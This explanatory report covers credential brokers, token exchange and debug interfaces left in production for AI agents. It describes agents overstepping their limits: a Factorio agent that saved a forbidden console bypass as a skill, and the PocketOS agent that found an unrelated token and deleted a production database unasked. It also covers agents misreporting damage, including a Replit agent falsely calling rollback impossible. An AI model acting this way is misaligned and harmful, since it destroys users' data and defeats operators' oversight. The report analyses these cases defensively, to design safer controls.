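Jin and colleagues compared their prototype, CapSeal, with two set-ups that gave the agent the secret directly. In scripted web scenarios designed to extract an API key, both direct set-ups exposed the key in every trial, while CapSeal never did. No set-up exposed an SSH key.

The misuse test is less informative because no unauthorised action succeeded in any of the three set-ups. It therefore shows no benefit from typed operations, the feature that sets CapSeal apart from simpler brokers. The 95% confidence interval for the misuse rate was 0–3.7%, which corresponds to about 100 trials per scenario. Every legitimate request succeeded in all three set-ups.

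### Short-lived tokens and token exchange

If the broker's own credential for the mail system covers 4,000 mailboxes, a mistake in the broker's policy can expose all of them. The broker can instead obtain a new token for each task if the service accepts OAuth tokens.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) standardised a way to do this. A program sends the authorization server a token that represents the user and, optionally, another that represents the agent. It can also name the service it will call and the scope it needs. If the request meets the server's policy, the server issues a new token, which lasts 60 seconds in one of the standard's examples.

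The new token can represent the user in two ways. Under impersonation, the service can't distinguish the agent from the employee. Under delegation, the token identifies both. A token for the calendar agent might contain:

```
{
  "sub": "employee@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "calendar-agent" },
  "aud": "https://calendar.example.com",
  "scope": "free-busy.read",
  "exp": 1796472060
}
```

Here `sub` identifies the employee whose authority the agent is using and `act` identifies the agent, so the calendar service can check and log both identities. The other fields give the intended service, the scope and the expiry time in seconds since 1970.

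If the calendar agent passes the work to a subagent, another token exchange can name the subagent in `act` and nest the calendar agent inside it. Jones and colleagues require services to base access decisions on the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed only for information, so the nested entry helps an investigator but does not restrict the subagent.

Many agents still impersonate the user. For example, outside services can't distinguish an agent operating a user's browser from the user (*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, 2025). Token exchange may also record only the user, because the authorization server decides whether to include the agent. McGuinness's Internet-Draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026) proposes fixed meanings for the fields that record delegation, because current systems use them inconsistently. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that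 a project at the US standards agency NIST and industry guidance both identify the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as an obstacle to adoption.

The token exchange is also easy to misconfigure. The audience of the user's original token is the agent's application, and the audience of the new token is the gateway. According to *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026), the most common mistake is to check the original token for the gateway's name.

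Tallam points out that token exchange narrows permissions only if the client requests less scope, and that a client may receive more scope than an earlier agent in the chain had. The original token stays valid after the exchange, and revoking it does not automatically revoke the new one. If an administrator revokes the employee's token 10 seconds after an exchange, the agent's 60-second token may work for another 50 seconds.

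Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, built a broker in which each new token can carry only a subset of the previous token's permissions, and revoking a token also cancels those derived from it. They report that MCP's July 2026 authorization rules do not require permissions to be narrowed in this way between agents. Three common agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) had no authorization controls of their own by default.

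They then simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker took over a subagent in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. The subagent could reach all 8,100 with a shared bearer token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. This gap follows from the set-up, because the shared token covered every action while the broker's tokens covered only the assigned subtask. The broker also rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens they tried. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code.

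*AI Identity* describes a method that could, in some cases, replace a long-lived refresh token for agents that work overnight. The agent asks the identity provider for access, and the provider sends a consent prompt to the employee's registered device. The provider issues a token only after the employee approves, so the agent may have to wait until morning.

### Tying a token to a key

Even a one-minute token can do damage if someone copies it. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, describe how to make the copy useless by itself:

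1. The client creates a private key and a matching public key. It proves to the authorization server that it has the private key, and the server ties the token to the public one.
2. For each request, the client uses the private key to sign a short statement. The statement covers the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token.
3. The service verifies the signature with the public key tied to the token, and checks that the statement matches the request.

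Someone who finds a leaked token in a log can't sign new requests. Copying a signed statement along with the token helps them little, because the statement applies to only one method and address, and the service can reject an identifier it has already seen.

The protection depends on where the private key is kept. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that hostile code inside the client can use the key without copying it. It can also sign statements with future dates and send them elsewhere, unless the service requires each statement to contain an unpredictable value the service chose. An agent's shell can do the same if it has access to the key. Dantuluri and Sundi found a similar limit in their broker, which accepted a stolen token when the attacker could also present the identity of the program the token belonged to. Keeping the key in a broker outside the agent's machine avoids much of this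 problem.

### Harmful requests that the policy allows

A broker supplies the password for any request the policy allows, including a harmful one. An outsider who can influence the agent therefore doesn't need the password, because the agent can make the request for them.

Kenney and colleagues rated eight threats with and without a vault, based on their own judgement rather than measurements. They multiplied likelihood by impact, for a maximum score of 25. With the vault, the score for pasting a secret into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, and the score for hostile instructions in documents fell from 25 to 12. The score for a connector with too much access fell only from 20 to 15, because the vault does not change what the service lets the credential do. They recommend separate credentials for reading and writing, fixed rules outside the model, and human approval for deletions, payments and publication.

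GitHub gives its workflow agents read access and sends their proposed changes to a buffer. After the agent exits, other software checks the type, number and content of the changes before making them. For example, a workflow might allow three pull requests (proposed code changes) per run. This works because a pull request can wait until the agent has finished. It would not suit an agent that needs one action to take effect before it can take the next, such as booking a meeting room before sending the invitations.

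### Secrets in one place

A broker also gathers credentials in one place for an attacker to target. In June 2024, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and applications, detected unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored for applications it hosts, and advised affected users to replace them. Kenney and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that such platforms concentrate credentials, but note that it doesn't show that every secret was stolen or misused.

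Someone with access to a broker may be able to use its secrets without reading them. In an earlier version of its documentation, Anthropic warned that anyone with an API key for a workspace could use that workspace's vaults in a new session. That person could act with the stored secrets even though Anthropic never returns them.

Giving each agent its own proxy, as in Maiti's design, limits the damage from a break-in, because an attacker who breaks into one proxy gets only that agent's keys. Maiti's fleet still had a central weakness because its auditor was an AI agent with SSH access to all nine machines. The auditor's actions went to a log it could not alter, and Maiti suggests having separately authorised systems do the scanning and the repairs. Jin and colleagues propose running the broker in a hardware-protected part of the processor, but leave this out of their prototype.

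Keeping secrets in one place helps when one needs replacing. When someone replaces or deletes a secret in Anthropic's vaults, the change takes effect in running sessions without a restart. Caching can delay such changes. By default, Docker caches a service secret fetched from a password manager, so the proxy may keep using it for up to 55 minutes after someone deletes it from the password manager.

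### Leaks through replies and redirects

The broker has to check replies as well as requests, because a service might return the key to the agent, for example by including the request's headers in an error message. For one class of secrets, Docker's proxy searches replies for the original value and several encoded forms, and masks any it finds. Docker says this can't guarantee secrecy, because the proxy doesn't inspect some kinds of connection and may miss a secret that the service has split or transformed.

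Anthropic's substitution applies only to outgoing requests. If a program uses its stored secret to get a session token, the new token arrives in the sandbox unmasked. Anthropic advises developers to get that token outside the sandbox and put it in the vault.

Secrets can also leak when the broker replaces a placeholder in the body of a request. The body often contains material the agent is working on, so the secret may end up in a document that the agent can read later. Anthropic lets developers restrict substitution to request headers, but the default covers both headers and body. Docker's proxy inserts custom secrets only in headers.

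A broker can also leak a secret by following a redirect, in which a service tells the client to repeat a request at another address. Kenney and colleagues recommend preventing redirects from carrying credentials to new destinations, although they did not test whether Corvic's vault prevents this. A broker should treat each redirect as a new request, check its destination, and attach a secret only if the policy allows it.

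### Credentials the agent finds elsewhere

A broker can't protect a token that somebody left in a file. The Georgia token that Claude used came from a public website, so a broker at Anthropic would never have stored it. Kenney and colleagues cite the security company GitGuardian's count of 23.8 million secrets in public code changes on GitHub in 2024, with the caution that a detected secret may no longer work.

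One remedy is to hide the files that hold credentials. GitHub gives its coding agents a read-only view of the host machine so they can use its compilers and scripts, but covers selected folders with empty ones. Someone has to know which folders to cover, and the healthcare fleet's keys were in places that its earlier hardening had missed.

Another remedy is to stop the agent from sending its own credentials. CapSeal's broker rejects sensitive authorization headers supplied by the agent. If the broker is also the only way out of the agent's network, the agent can't use those headers to send a token it read from a file. It could still put the token in the web address or body of a request, so the broker has to restrict those as well. Docker's proxy overwrites the authentication header on encrypted requests when it has a matching credential, but on unencrypted requests it keeps any credential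 the client supplied.

### What a broker costs to run

Brokers add little delay. In Jin and colleagues' tests, CapSeal added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to a web request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command, with both targets on the local machine. Dantuluri and Sundi measured 2.6 microseconds for an authorization check. Maiti gives no figure for the proxy, but reports that the sandbox around each agent adds 2–5 milliseconds to opening a connection, compared with 500–3,000 milliseconds for a model call.

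Configuration takes more effort because each service accepts credentials in its own way, as the FRED failure showed. Some programs check the format of a key at start-up and may reject a placeholder. Others, including many that call Amazon's cloud services, use the secret to compute a signature, so a placeholder produces an invalid one. Teams that rely on SSH forwarding have to change how they work before they can use CapSeal.

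The broker also has to stay available. *HDP* (2026) notes that token exchange requires a reachable authorization server, and proposes a delegation record that others can verify offline. That record complements rather than replaces access tokens, so an agent that needs a new token still has to wait for the server. During an outage, an engineer may put the key back into an environment variable to get the agent working and leave it there long after the broker recovers.

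## Debug and test facilities left in production

A debug facility is an interface, account, flag or log added for development or repair rather than for normal use. Many skip a check on purpose because it got in the way of the work. During an outage, an engineer might connect the agent in the running example straight to the customer database, meaning to undo this the next morning. Debug facilities become bypass paths if they stay in place once the system handles real customers' data.

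MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the standard definition of active debug code in *CWE-489*: "The product is released with debugging code still enabled or active." Such code at least gives an attacker information about the system's settings, and at worst gives complete control. MITRE's example is a login page that stops checking passwords when a request includes an extra debug setting. Design reviews and tests tend to miss these entry points because nobody intends to ship them. A related attack pattern, quoted in CIRCL's *CWE-489*, also covers sample, demonstration and test interfaces.

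### Five kinds of facility

| Facility | Why people build it | What it can do | Why it stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debug endpoint or console | To inspect a running system or send it commands | Often anything the service itself can do | Engineers expect to need it again |
| Test account | To try out features without a real customer | Whatever the tests need, sometimes with an administrator's rights | Automated tests still log in with it |
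| Flag that switches off a check | To test one part of a system without setting up logins or approvals | Allow every action the check would have blocked | Everything keeps working with the flag on |
| Dormant code | To provide a feature that the company later stopped using | Whatever the feature could do, with the surrounding program's credentials | Deleting it takes effort and might break something |
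| Verbose log | To show exactly what two programs sent each other | Nothing by itself, but a reader can use any credential in it | Old entries might help with the next fault |

Dormant code fits MITRE's definition only loosely, since it may once have been an ordinary feature. It belongs here because it causes the same problem, which is that a program can still run code that nobody maintains or expects to run.

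A debug endpoint often meets two of the three conditions for a usable bypass path by design: it requires no credential and applies no policy. The third is that the agent can reach it. Keeping the endpoint's address secret gives little protection, because an agent fixing a fault may find it in source code or an error message. A forgotten debug endpoint may also have no users to report a problem, unlike an old endpoint kept for compatibility.

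### The sendmail debug option

On the evening of November 2, 1988, a self-copying program began to spread across the internet. *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) describes how it reached thousands of machines and disrupted the network for days. It spread partly through sendmail, the program that delivered mail on most computers running Berkeley's version of Unix.

Sendmail had a debug option that let testers confirm that mail was arriving at a site without running the code that works out addresses. With the option on, a sender could name commands in place of a recipient and the receiving machine would run them, which Sendmail did not normally allow for incoming mail. The worm used this to start a copy of itself on the next machine. *Sendmail Debug Mode*, an analysis from MIT, repeats a rumour that the feature's author added it to get around security on a test machine.

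Sendmail's debug option stayed in production largely because it was useful. Sendmail was hard to configure, and Spafford reports that administrators often needed the option and that many vendors and sites left it in. Several people told Berkeley during the 4.2BSD release that debug mode was on by default. According to the MIT analysis, it was still on by default in the next release, 4.3BSD, and in Sun's versions. MIT's Project Athena was among the sites that turned it off, which would have been harder for sites without the source code.

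Gutekunst (1988), who maintained sendmail at the computer maker Pyramid, described in *Internet Virus* having examined debug mode years earlier and left it in. Gutekunst had judged it more useful than hazardous, without noticing that it let any user send mail to a program, and added that even someone who noticed might not have seen the danger at once. *Worms and fixing blame*, another post about the worm, accepts that sendmail needed debug features, even one that could open a shell, but objects to this one because it was undocumented and on by default.

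Berkeley shipped its repaired version of sendmail with debug mode off. Spafford noted that this did not help administrators who needed to turn it on, and suggested that sendmail require the system administrator's password before entering debug mode. He also warned against building a fixed password into the program, because many sites would then have the same password and seldom change it. Turning off debug mode would not have stopped the worm by itself, because the worm also exploited a flaw in a second program and guessed users' passwords.

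### Knight Capital's dormant code

In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million when its own software ran code that the firm had not used for nine years. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the incident, which involved no attacker.

Knight's order router took each customer's order, called a parent order, and sent one or more smaller child orders to the exchanges. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the parent order.

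- In 2003, Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
- In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to another part of the router's code. Nobody retested Power Peg, which could no longer tell when to stop.
- From July 27, 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once activated it. A technician missed one of the eight servers.
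- On August 1, from about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
- Orders carrying the reused flag then reached the eighth server and started Power Peg.

The router turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. The loss was roughly $10 million a minute. In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made things worse because incoming orders still carried the flag, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

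Knight had checks before orders reached the router, but not enough after it. The 212 parent orders went through the earlier checks, and the router then sent out millions of child orders without comparing them with the orders it had received. The unexplained trades collected in one account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop new orders. The main risk-monitoring screen had no automatic alerts, so it depended on people watching it, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

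Knight also had no written procedure for installing code on the router and did not require a second technician to review the work. The SEC believed a simple double-check could have prevented the losses. SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the first brought under the regulator's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

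Knight had received a warning ten months earlier, in October 2011. After a weekend disaster-recovery test, one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the test data to generate prices on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system and added the test data to a checklist, but it did not consider more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

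### Tools on developers' machines

Agent platforms have many new debugging tools. Developers use MCP Inspector, for example, to test and debug MCP servers. It has a page in the developer's browser and a proxy, a small server on the developer's machine. The proxy can start other programs, because many MCP servers are local programs that need to be launched.

GitHub's *GHSA-7f8r-222p-6f5g* (2025), the advisory for CVE-2025-49596, reports that versions before 0.14.1 had no authentication between the page and the proxy. Anyone who could get a request to the proxy could make it run commands. Running the proxy on the developer's own machine did not protect it, because a malicious web page in the developer's browser can send requests to local programs. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity.

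Version 0.14.1 added the missing authentication. According to the current Model Context Protocol documentation, the Inspector creates a new token each time it starts and requires it for every backend operation, including listing and ending open sessions. By default, the Inspector accepts connections only from the same machine. It also rejects requests addressed to unfamiliar host names, which prevents a hostile website from posing as a local page and reading the token. Developers can switch authentication off with a setting whose name begins with "DANGEROUSLY".

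The Inspector still needs to be able to start programs, so later flaws could expose that ability again. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Modelcontextprotocol/Inspector package* lists one that lasted until version 0.16.6. It let an untrusted MCP server insert a script into the Inspector's page and use the proxy to run commands. A token does little to stop such a script, because it runs inside the page, which already has the token.

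The token may not keep out other programs on the same machine either, since the server puts it into the page on every load. A coding agent whose shell can open that page could presumably use the Inspector to start a program outside the agent's sandbox. An egress control that covers only outside destinations would not prevent this, so the sandbox also has to restrict local connections.

MCPJam inspector, a similar tool, had a more serious flaw in January 2026. GitHub's *GHSA-232v-j27c-5pp6* (2026) reports that it accepted connections from the network by default and required no login. An attacker could exploit this flaw without any action by the developer, whereas the MCP Inspector flaw required the developer to click a malicious link. Version 1.4.3 of MCPJam inspector fixed the flaw.

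### A development interface in production

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) is a framework for building and running agents. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-4810 Detail* (2026) describes a flaw that let anyone run code on a server hosting ADK without logging in. Google rated the flaw's severity 9.3. Customers had to deploy the corrected version to their production systems and update any copies of ADK's web interface on their own machines.

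The NVD entry links to the release notes for ADK version 1.27.4 but does not name the faulty component. In that version, Google restricted the endpoints behind its visual agent builder to the development web interface and disabled them in production deployments. The builder is therefore probably the source of at least part of the problem. Google's *Release 1.18.0* (2025) introduced it as a way to build and debug agents in one place.

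A second record, OSV's *CVE-2026-79707* (2026), names the builder directly and reports that in versions 1.9.0 to 1.21.0, the builder's endpoint let anyone read files on the server without logging in. If that range is right, the endpoint shipped well before Google announced the feature it served.

The fix depends on where the tool belongs. An inspector is useful on a developer's machine, but it can reach the developer's source code and logins there, so it needs authentication and restricted network access. A visual builder usually has no use on a production server, where it can reach the service's credentials and customers' data, so the operator can leave it out. Fixing an inspector requires every developer to upgrade, and fixing a visual builder requires replacing every running copy.

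### A bypass that an agent saved as a skill

These advisories concern what outsiders could do, but an agent has also found and used such an interface. In *Prime Agent*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an open-source agent program that lets a model write skills, which are procedures it can reuse. They tested it on Factorio, a game about building automated factories.

In one run, the agent found it could use RCON, a console for sending commands to the game's server, to put materials directly into its machines without mining or transporting them. It did this despite a recurring reminder not to cheat, and saved the method as a skill. The reminder was only an instruction in the prompt, and the console still accepted the commands.

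Karten and colleagues call this the central safety failure of letting an agent refine its own tools and notes. They describe it in a single paragraph, without naming the model or giving the number of runs, so the case shows that this can happen but not how often. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, adds that later refinement optimised the bypass further, but Karten and colleagues mention only that the agent preserved it.

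Saving a skill changes how often a rare discovery matters. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of finding a certain bypass in any one task, and the company runs 500 tasks. If the agent forgets each discovery, it will use the bypass in about 5 tasks. If the first discovery becomes a skill that every later task uses, the expected number is about 400:

Σ (1 − 0.99ⁱ) for i = 1 to 500 ≈ 402

The term in brackets is the chance that the agent has found the bypass by task i. Real agents won't use every skill in every task, so 402 is an upper estimate for this example. The effect can occur without the agent becoming more inclined to break rules, because a later session receives the bypass as a working procedure, perhaps without the instruction that forbade it.

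In Prime Agent, a skill belongs to one session unless someone requests that it become global, which lets later sessions use it too. The program records the reason for each change and keeps earlier versions, so an operator can undo a bad change once somebody notices it. Even then, copies may remain in the agent's memories or in its instructions for subagents. Karten and colleagues also suggest using records of past sessions to train later models. If those records contain the bypass, a new model might learn it, and deleting the skill would not remove it from that model.

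*Self-Harness* (2026) describes a more controlled way for a model to change the program around it. The model proposes a limited edit, and the system tests it and applies it only if performance does not drop. This method improved results in all nine combinations of models and benchmarks in the study. But the Factorio skill would probably pass a test that measures only performance, because free materials help a factory grow.

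A safer test would run each new skill in an environment that offers only the permitted interfaces, so that a skill that depends on the console would fail. Zabolotnii proposes tying each approval to specific versions of the component and the rules, so that a change to either requires a new approval. Applied to skills, this would prevent an agent from getting a harmless procedure approved and later adding a bypass. Closing the console is more reliable, because every saved copy of the skill then stops working.

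### Leaving debug code out of the release

MITRE's main advice is to remove debug code before deployment. The safest way is to build the production version without it. If a flag only disables the code, anyone who can change the flag can re-enable the code, including an agent with permission to edit the settings file.

Automated source code analysis can find some leftover debug code, and MITRE rates the method's effectiveness as high. The tools typically search for known patterns, so they may miss a team's custom debug switch. Reviewers can catch some of what the tools miss by asking whether the production system needs each new endpoint.

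Removing old code from a release does not protect a server that never receives the release, as happened at Knight. Deployment software can compare the code on every server with the approved version and block requests to any server that doesn't match. This check would have caught Knight's eighth server before the market opened. Rollbacks need the same care, since an older version may restore code that the current one removed.

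Test accounts are easier to remove if each test creates its own account at the start and deletes it at the end. If testing and production use separate login systems, a test password left in a script won't work on the production database. Test data needs a label so that production software can recognise and reject it.

### Flags with an owner and an expiry date

A flag that switches off a check should have a named owner, a purpose and an end date. For example, a team might need to skip the approval step in the running example during a load test:

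```
flag:         skip_deletion_approval
owner:        customer-data team
purpose:      load test, ticket 2291
allowed in:   test environment only
expires:      2026-12-11
after expiry: approval required
```

When a flag that turns off the approval step expires, the step should come back automatically. A reminder a few days earlier gives the flag's owner time to object. The team then has to request any extension and give a reason. Without an end date, the flag stays on until somebody remembers to turn it off. A warning in the flag's name, such as "DANGEROUSLY_OMIT_AUTH", helps only people who read the settings.

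After a flag expires, the team should delete the code behind it and never reuse the name. An expiry date in 2003 might have prompted Knight to decide what to do with Power Peg nine years before the accident. But expiry alone would not have prevented the accident if the code had stayed on a server and a new feature had reused the flag.

A program should also keep the check in place when it doesn't recognise a setting's value. Exploit Intel's *CWE-489* lists a 2026 flaw in Unfurl, which exposed its debugger because of how it read a setting stored as text. This mistake is easy to make in Python, where any non-empty text counts as true, so a program that reads the word "False" as text may turn the debugger on.

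### Normal authorisation for diagnostics

Engineers need to inspect production systems, but their diagnostic tools can use the same login and policy checks as everything else, with separate permissions for reading and for making changes. An agent investigating slow queries could then see how long each query took but could not use the same console to delete an account.

MCP Inspector's token suits a tool with one user, but it shows only that the caller has the token. On a shared production console, each engineer and agent needs a separate identity, for the same reasons that agents should not share a service account.

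### Secrets in logs

MITRE notes that active debug code can lead to a second weakness, CWE-215, in which programmers put sensitive information into debugging code. Verbose logs are a common example. An engineer debugging a failed login may log the whole request, including the password or token. An agent that later reads the log to investigate a fault then has a credential that no broker controls.

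MCP Inspector masks secrets in its view of network traffic, but the user can reveal them, and two other views show traffic exactly as sent. This is reasonable for a developer working alone. In production, the program should remove secrets before writing a log entry, because masking them only on screen leaves them in the log file.

Logging only an approved list of fields is safer than filtering out text that looks like a password, because the filter will miss new types of token. The program can log a keyed fingerprint of a token instead of the token itself, so investigators can still connect requests that used the same token. More detailed logging can switch off automatically after an hour or so.

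If a secret does get into a log, the team needs to replace the secret as well as clean the file.

### Emergency access

Operators may object that a system without debug facilities is also dangerous. If the gateway fails while customers are locked out of their accounts, an engineer may need to reach the database directly. Gutekunst defended sendmail's debug mode as a big help when mail went wrong. Zabolotnii acknowledges that failing closed can cause harm, such as delayed medical care or a service outage.

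This is a good argument for having an emergency route, but the route doesn't have to stay open between emergencies. It can work as follows:

1. An engineer requests access and specifies the incident, the system, the operations needed and an end time.
2. A second person who knows the system approves that particular request. If the engineer later needs another operation, that takes another approval.
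3. A credential broker issues a credential in the engineer's name. It covers only those operations and expires at the end time, perhaps 60 minutes later.
4. The system alerts the security team and records every command in a log that the engineer cannot alter.
5. Access ends automatically. The next day, someone other than the engineer reads the log and checks that no temporary account, flag or copied key remains.

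Using the route this way is not a bypass, even though it avoids the gateway, because the policy replaces the gateway's check with the second person's approval. The approval system and the broker must therefore keep working when the gateway is down. The agent must not be able to approve requests or use the engineer's session. If the engineer works on a machine where a coding agent runs under the same account, the agent may also get the emergency access.

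The second person may approve requests too readily, as most of Anthropic's testers did when a dangerous command appeared among routine prompts. Emergency requests should be much rarer than permission prompts, so each is easier to take seriously. If they become common, engineers probably lack some ordinary permission or tool, and adding it would be better than approving the same exception repeatedly.

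A harder problem arises when nobody is available to approve. Zabolotnii's rule is that a missed review must lead to a delay or a stop, never to automatic approval. A company can make this workable by keeping two people on call and deciding in advance what one person may do alone. One person could be allowed to stop the agent, because that usually requires far less authority than changing data. Stopping some systems can do harm, so those also need a safe fallback.

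Knight had not given its technology staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a failing system from the market. If its orders went out at a steady rate, one person with the authority to disconnect the router could have prevented about eight-ninths of the trades by doing so after five minutes.

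## The PocketOS database deletion, traced step by step

On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept the database on Railway, an application hosting service.

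Crane gave the founder's account on X the day after the deletion, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab gave Railway's account on the company's blog soon afterwards, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on the request that deleted the data, but the details of what the agent was doing beforehand come mainly from Crane.

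1. The agent was working on a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, which is a storage disk attached to an application. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains with Railway's command-line program.
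4. It sent Railway's API a single request containing the token and the volume's identifier. The volume held production data, and Railway deleted it at once.

Crane writes that this took nine seconds but doesn't say whether that includes the search for the token. Within ten minutes, Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible".

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that no longer had their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway later recovered the data, and Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*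 reported on April 27 that Crane had confirmed the recovery.

### Why the backups seemed to be gone

Railway's customers can schedule backups of a volume. Crane found that PocketOS's backups had disappeared along with the volume, and pointed to a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion spread to the backups' records, which made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, even those who haven't set up any backups.

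Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, report that Railway restored the data from its own backups. They describe a similar recovery in February 2026, after a coding agent at DataTalks.Club deleted a production database on Amazon's cloud together with its automated snapshots. Amazon's support staff held another snapshot internally, and the data was restored a day later. In both cases, neither the agent nor the customer could reach the surviving copy, so the customer had to wait for the provider.

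### How the faults combined

The agent's machine could connect to Railway's API, the token worked there, and the API deleted the volume without a delay or a confirmation.

Abdelwahab describes the bearer token as long-lived and account-scoped. Account scope is the widest access Railway offers, so the token covered everything in the account, including every workspace, although PocketOS needed it only for domains.

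When someone deleted a volume in the dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it and emailed a link for restoring it. The API lacked this delay, so deletions through it took effect immediately. Abdelwahab calls the API route a legacy endpoint, but in mid-April Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* still listed the operation, with a warning that it permanently deletes the volume and its data.

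Another customer had lost a production database the same way on April 13, eleven days before PocketOS. In *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), the customer describes deleting the wrong volume through the API while trying to fix a conflict between two volumes. A Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard: "The GraphQL API bypasses this safeguard and deletes immediately." (GraphQL is the query language the API uses.) The customer called the deletion their own mistake, so the hazard did not depend on an AI agent.

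Railway's *Changelog #0284* (2026), published on April 3, announced a 48-hour grace period for deleting a whole project from the command line, but three weeks later, deleting a volume through the API still had no grace period.

The only restrictions on the agent itself seem to have been instructions. Crane cites rules in Cursor's system prompt and in PocketOS's project settings, including one against destructive commands in git, a version-control program, that the user had not requested. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so an agent could have followed this rule and still sent the request. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the incident to illustrate a method for judging whether insurance could cover a loss caused by an AI system. The paper reports that the agent had instructions not to touch production, but nothing technical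 enforced them. The method scores prompt-only prohibitions low for this reason.

Cursor advertises guardrails that can stop destructive shell commands. Crane calls their failure catastrophic but does not say whether PocketOS had set Cursor to ask before running commands, so it is hard to tell whether a check failed or was never switched on.

### How often agents use a credential they find

One incident can't show how common this behaviour is. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's credential in a database table and gave agents less access than some tasks required. The agents used the credential in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused a request.

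That is 0.6%, but most agents never saw the credential. Qwen3.5-9B found it in 70 trials and used it in 20, while Gemma-4-12B found it in 34 and used it in 4. In the one task designed to test this, the agents never found the credential. They guessed administrator identities instead in 127 of 288 trials, and the databases rejected every guess.

These were small models, far weaker than the one at PocketOS, and Kaya and colleagues counted the 24 cases only after seeing the results. Still, the cases resemble Crane's account, in which an agent that lacked access looked for a stronger credential and used it.

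### The written "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent replied by quoting its rules and listing how it had broken them. According to the reply, it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Crane presents the reply as an admission, "the agent on the record, in writing".

By the time Crane asked, the conversation presumably contained the rules, the command and the news of what had gone wrong, and a language model can generate a plausible apology from those. The agent could have given much the same reply if it had misread the identifier or never considered which environment the volume belonged to. Alvim (2026) argues in *Bad Vibes* that an agent can no more confess than a beetle walking across a keyboard. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* also advised caution because some of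 the details came from the chatbot.

Crane confirms that the rules mentioned in the text existed, and Railway confirms the request. The supposed guess has no such confirmation, although Abdelwahab also writes that the agent "decided" deletion was a reasonable step. A log of what the agent read and wrote before the deletion would be better evidence, but neither account includes one.

Agents' reports are unreliable even about simpler facts than motives, such as what the agent changed. In at least a fifth of the damaging trials that Kaya and colleagues ran, the agent never gave a usable report of the damage, usually because it had reached its limit on turns. In at least 4% of the reports they did write, agents missed or denied the change. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a production database and told its user that a rollback was impossible, but Replit's rollback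 then restored the data.

### Who was responsible

Crane blames both Cursor and Railway. Railway's API required no confirmation, its tokens allowed any operation, and Railway kept backups in the same volume as the data. Crane also objects that the day before the deletion, Railway was promoting its MCP server, which relied on the same permissions, to users of coding agents.

Abdelwahab disputes the point about tokens, noting that Railway already had tokens limited to one workspace or one project, as well as OAuth for outside applications. But he concedes that the interface did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access. A customer, pascal, had been similarly confused about two years earlier, assuming from the names of Railway's settings that project tokens did not work with the API.

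Each side is partly right. Railway's tokens could be limited to one environment, such as staging or production, but not to particular operations. Railway's *Public API* describes project tokens as covering a single environment and mentions no way to restrict them to domains. PocketOS's domains presumably led to its production service, so the narrowest token that could manage them would have been a production token, which could probably have deleted the production volume too. Choosing the right scope from Railway's list might therefore not have saved the database.

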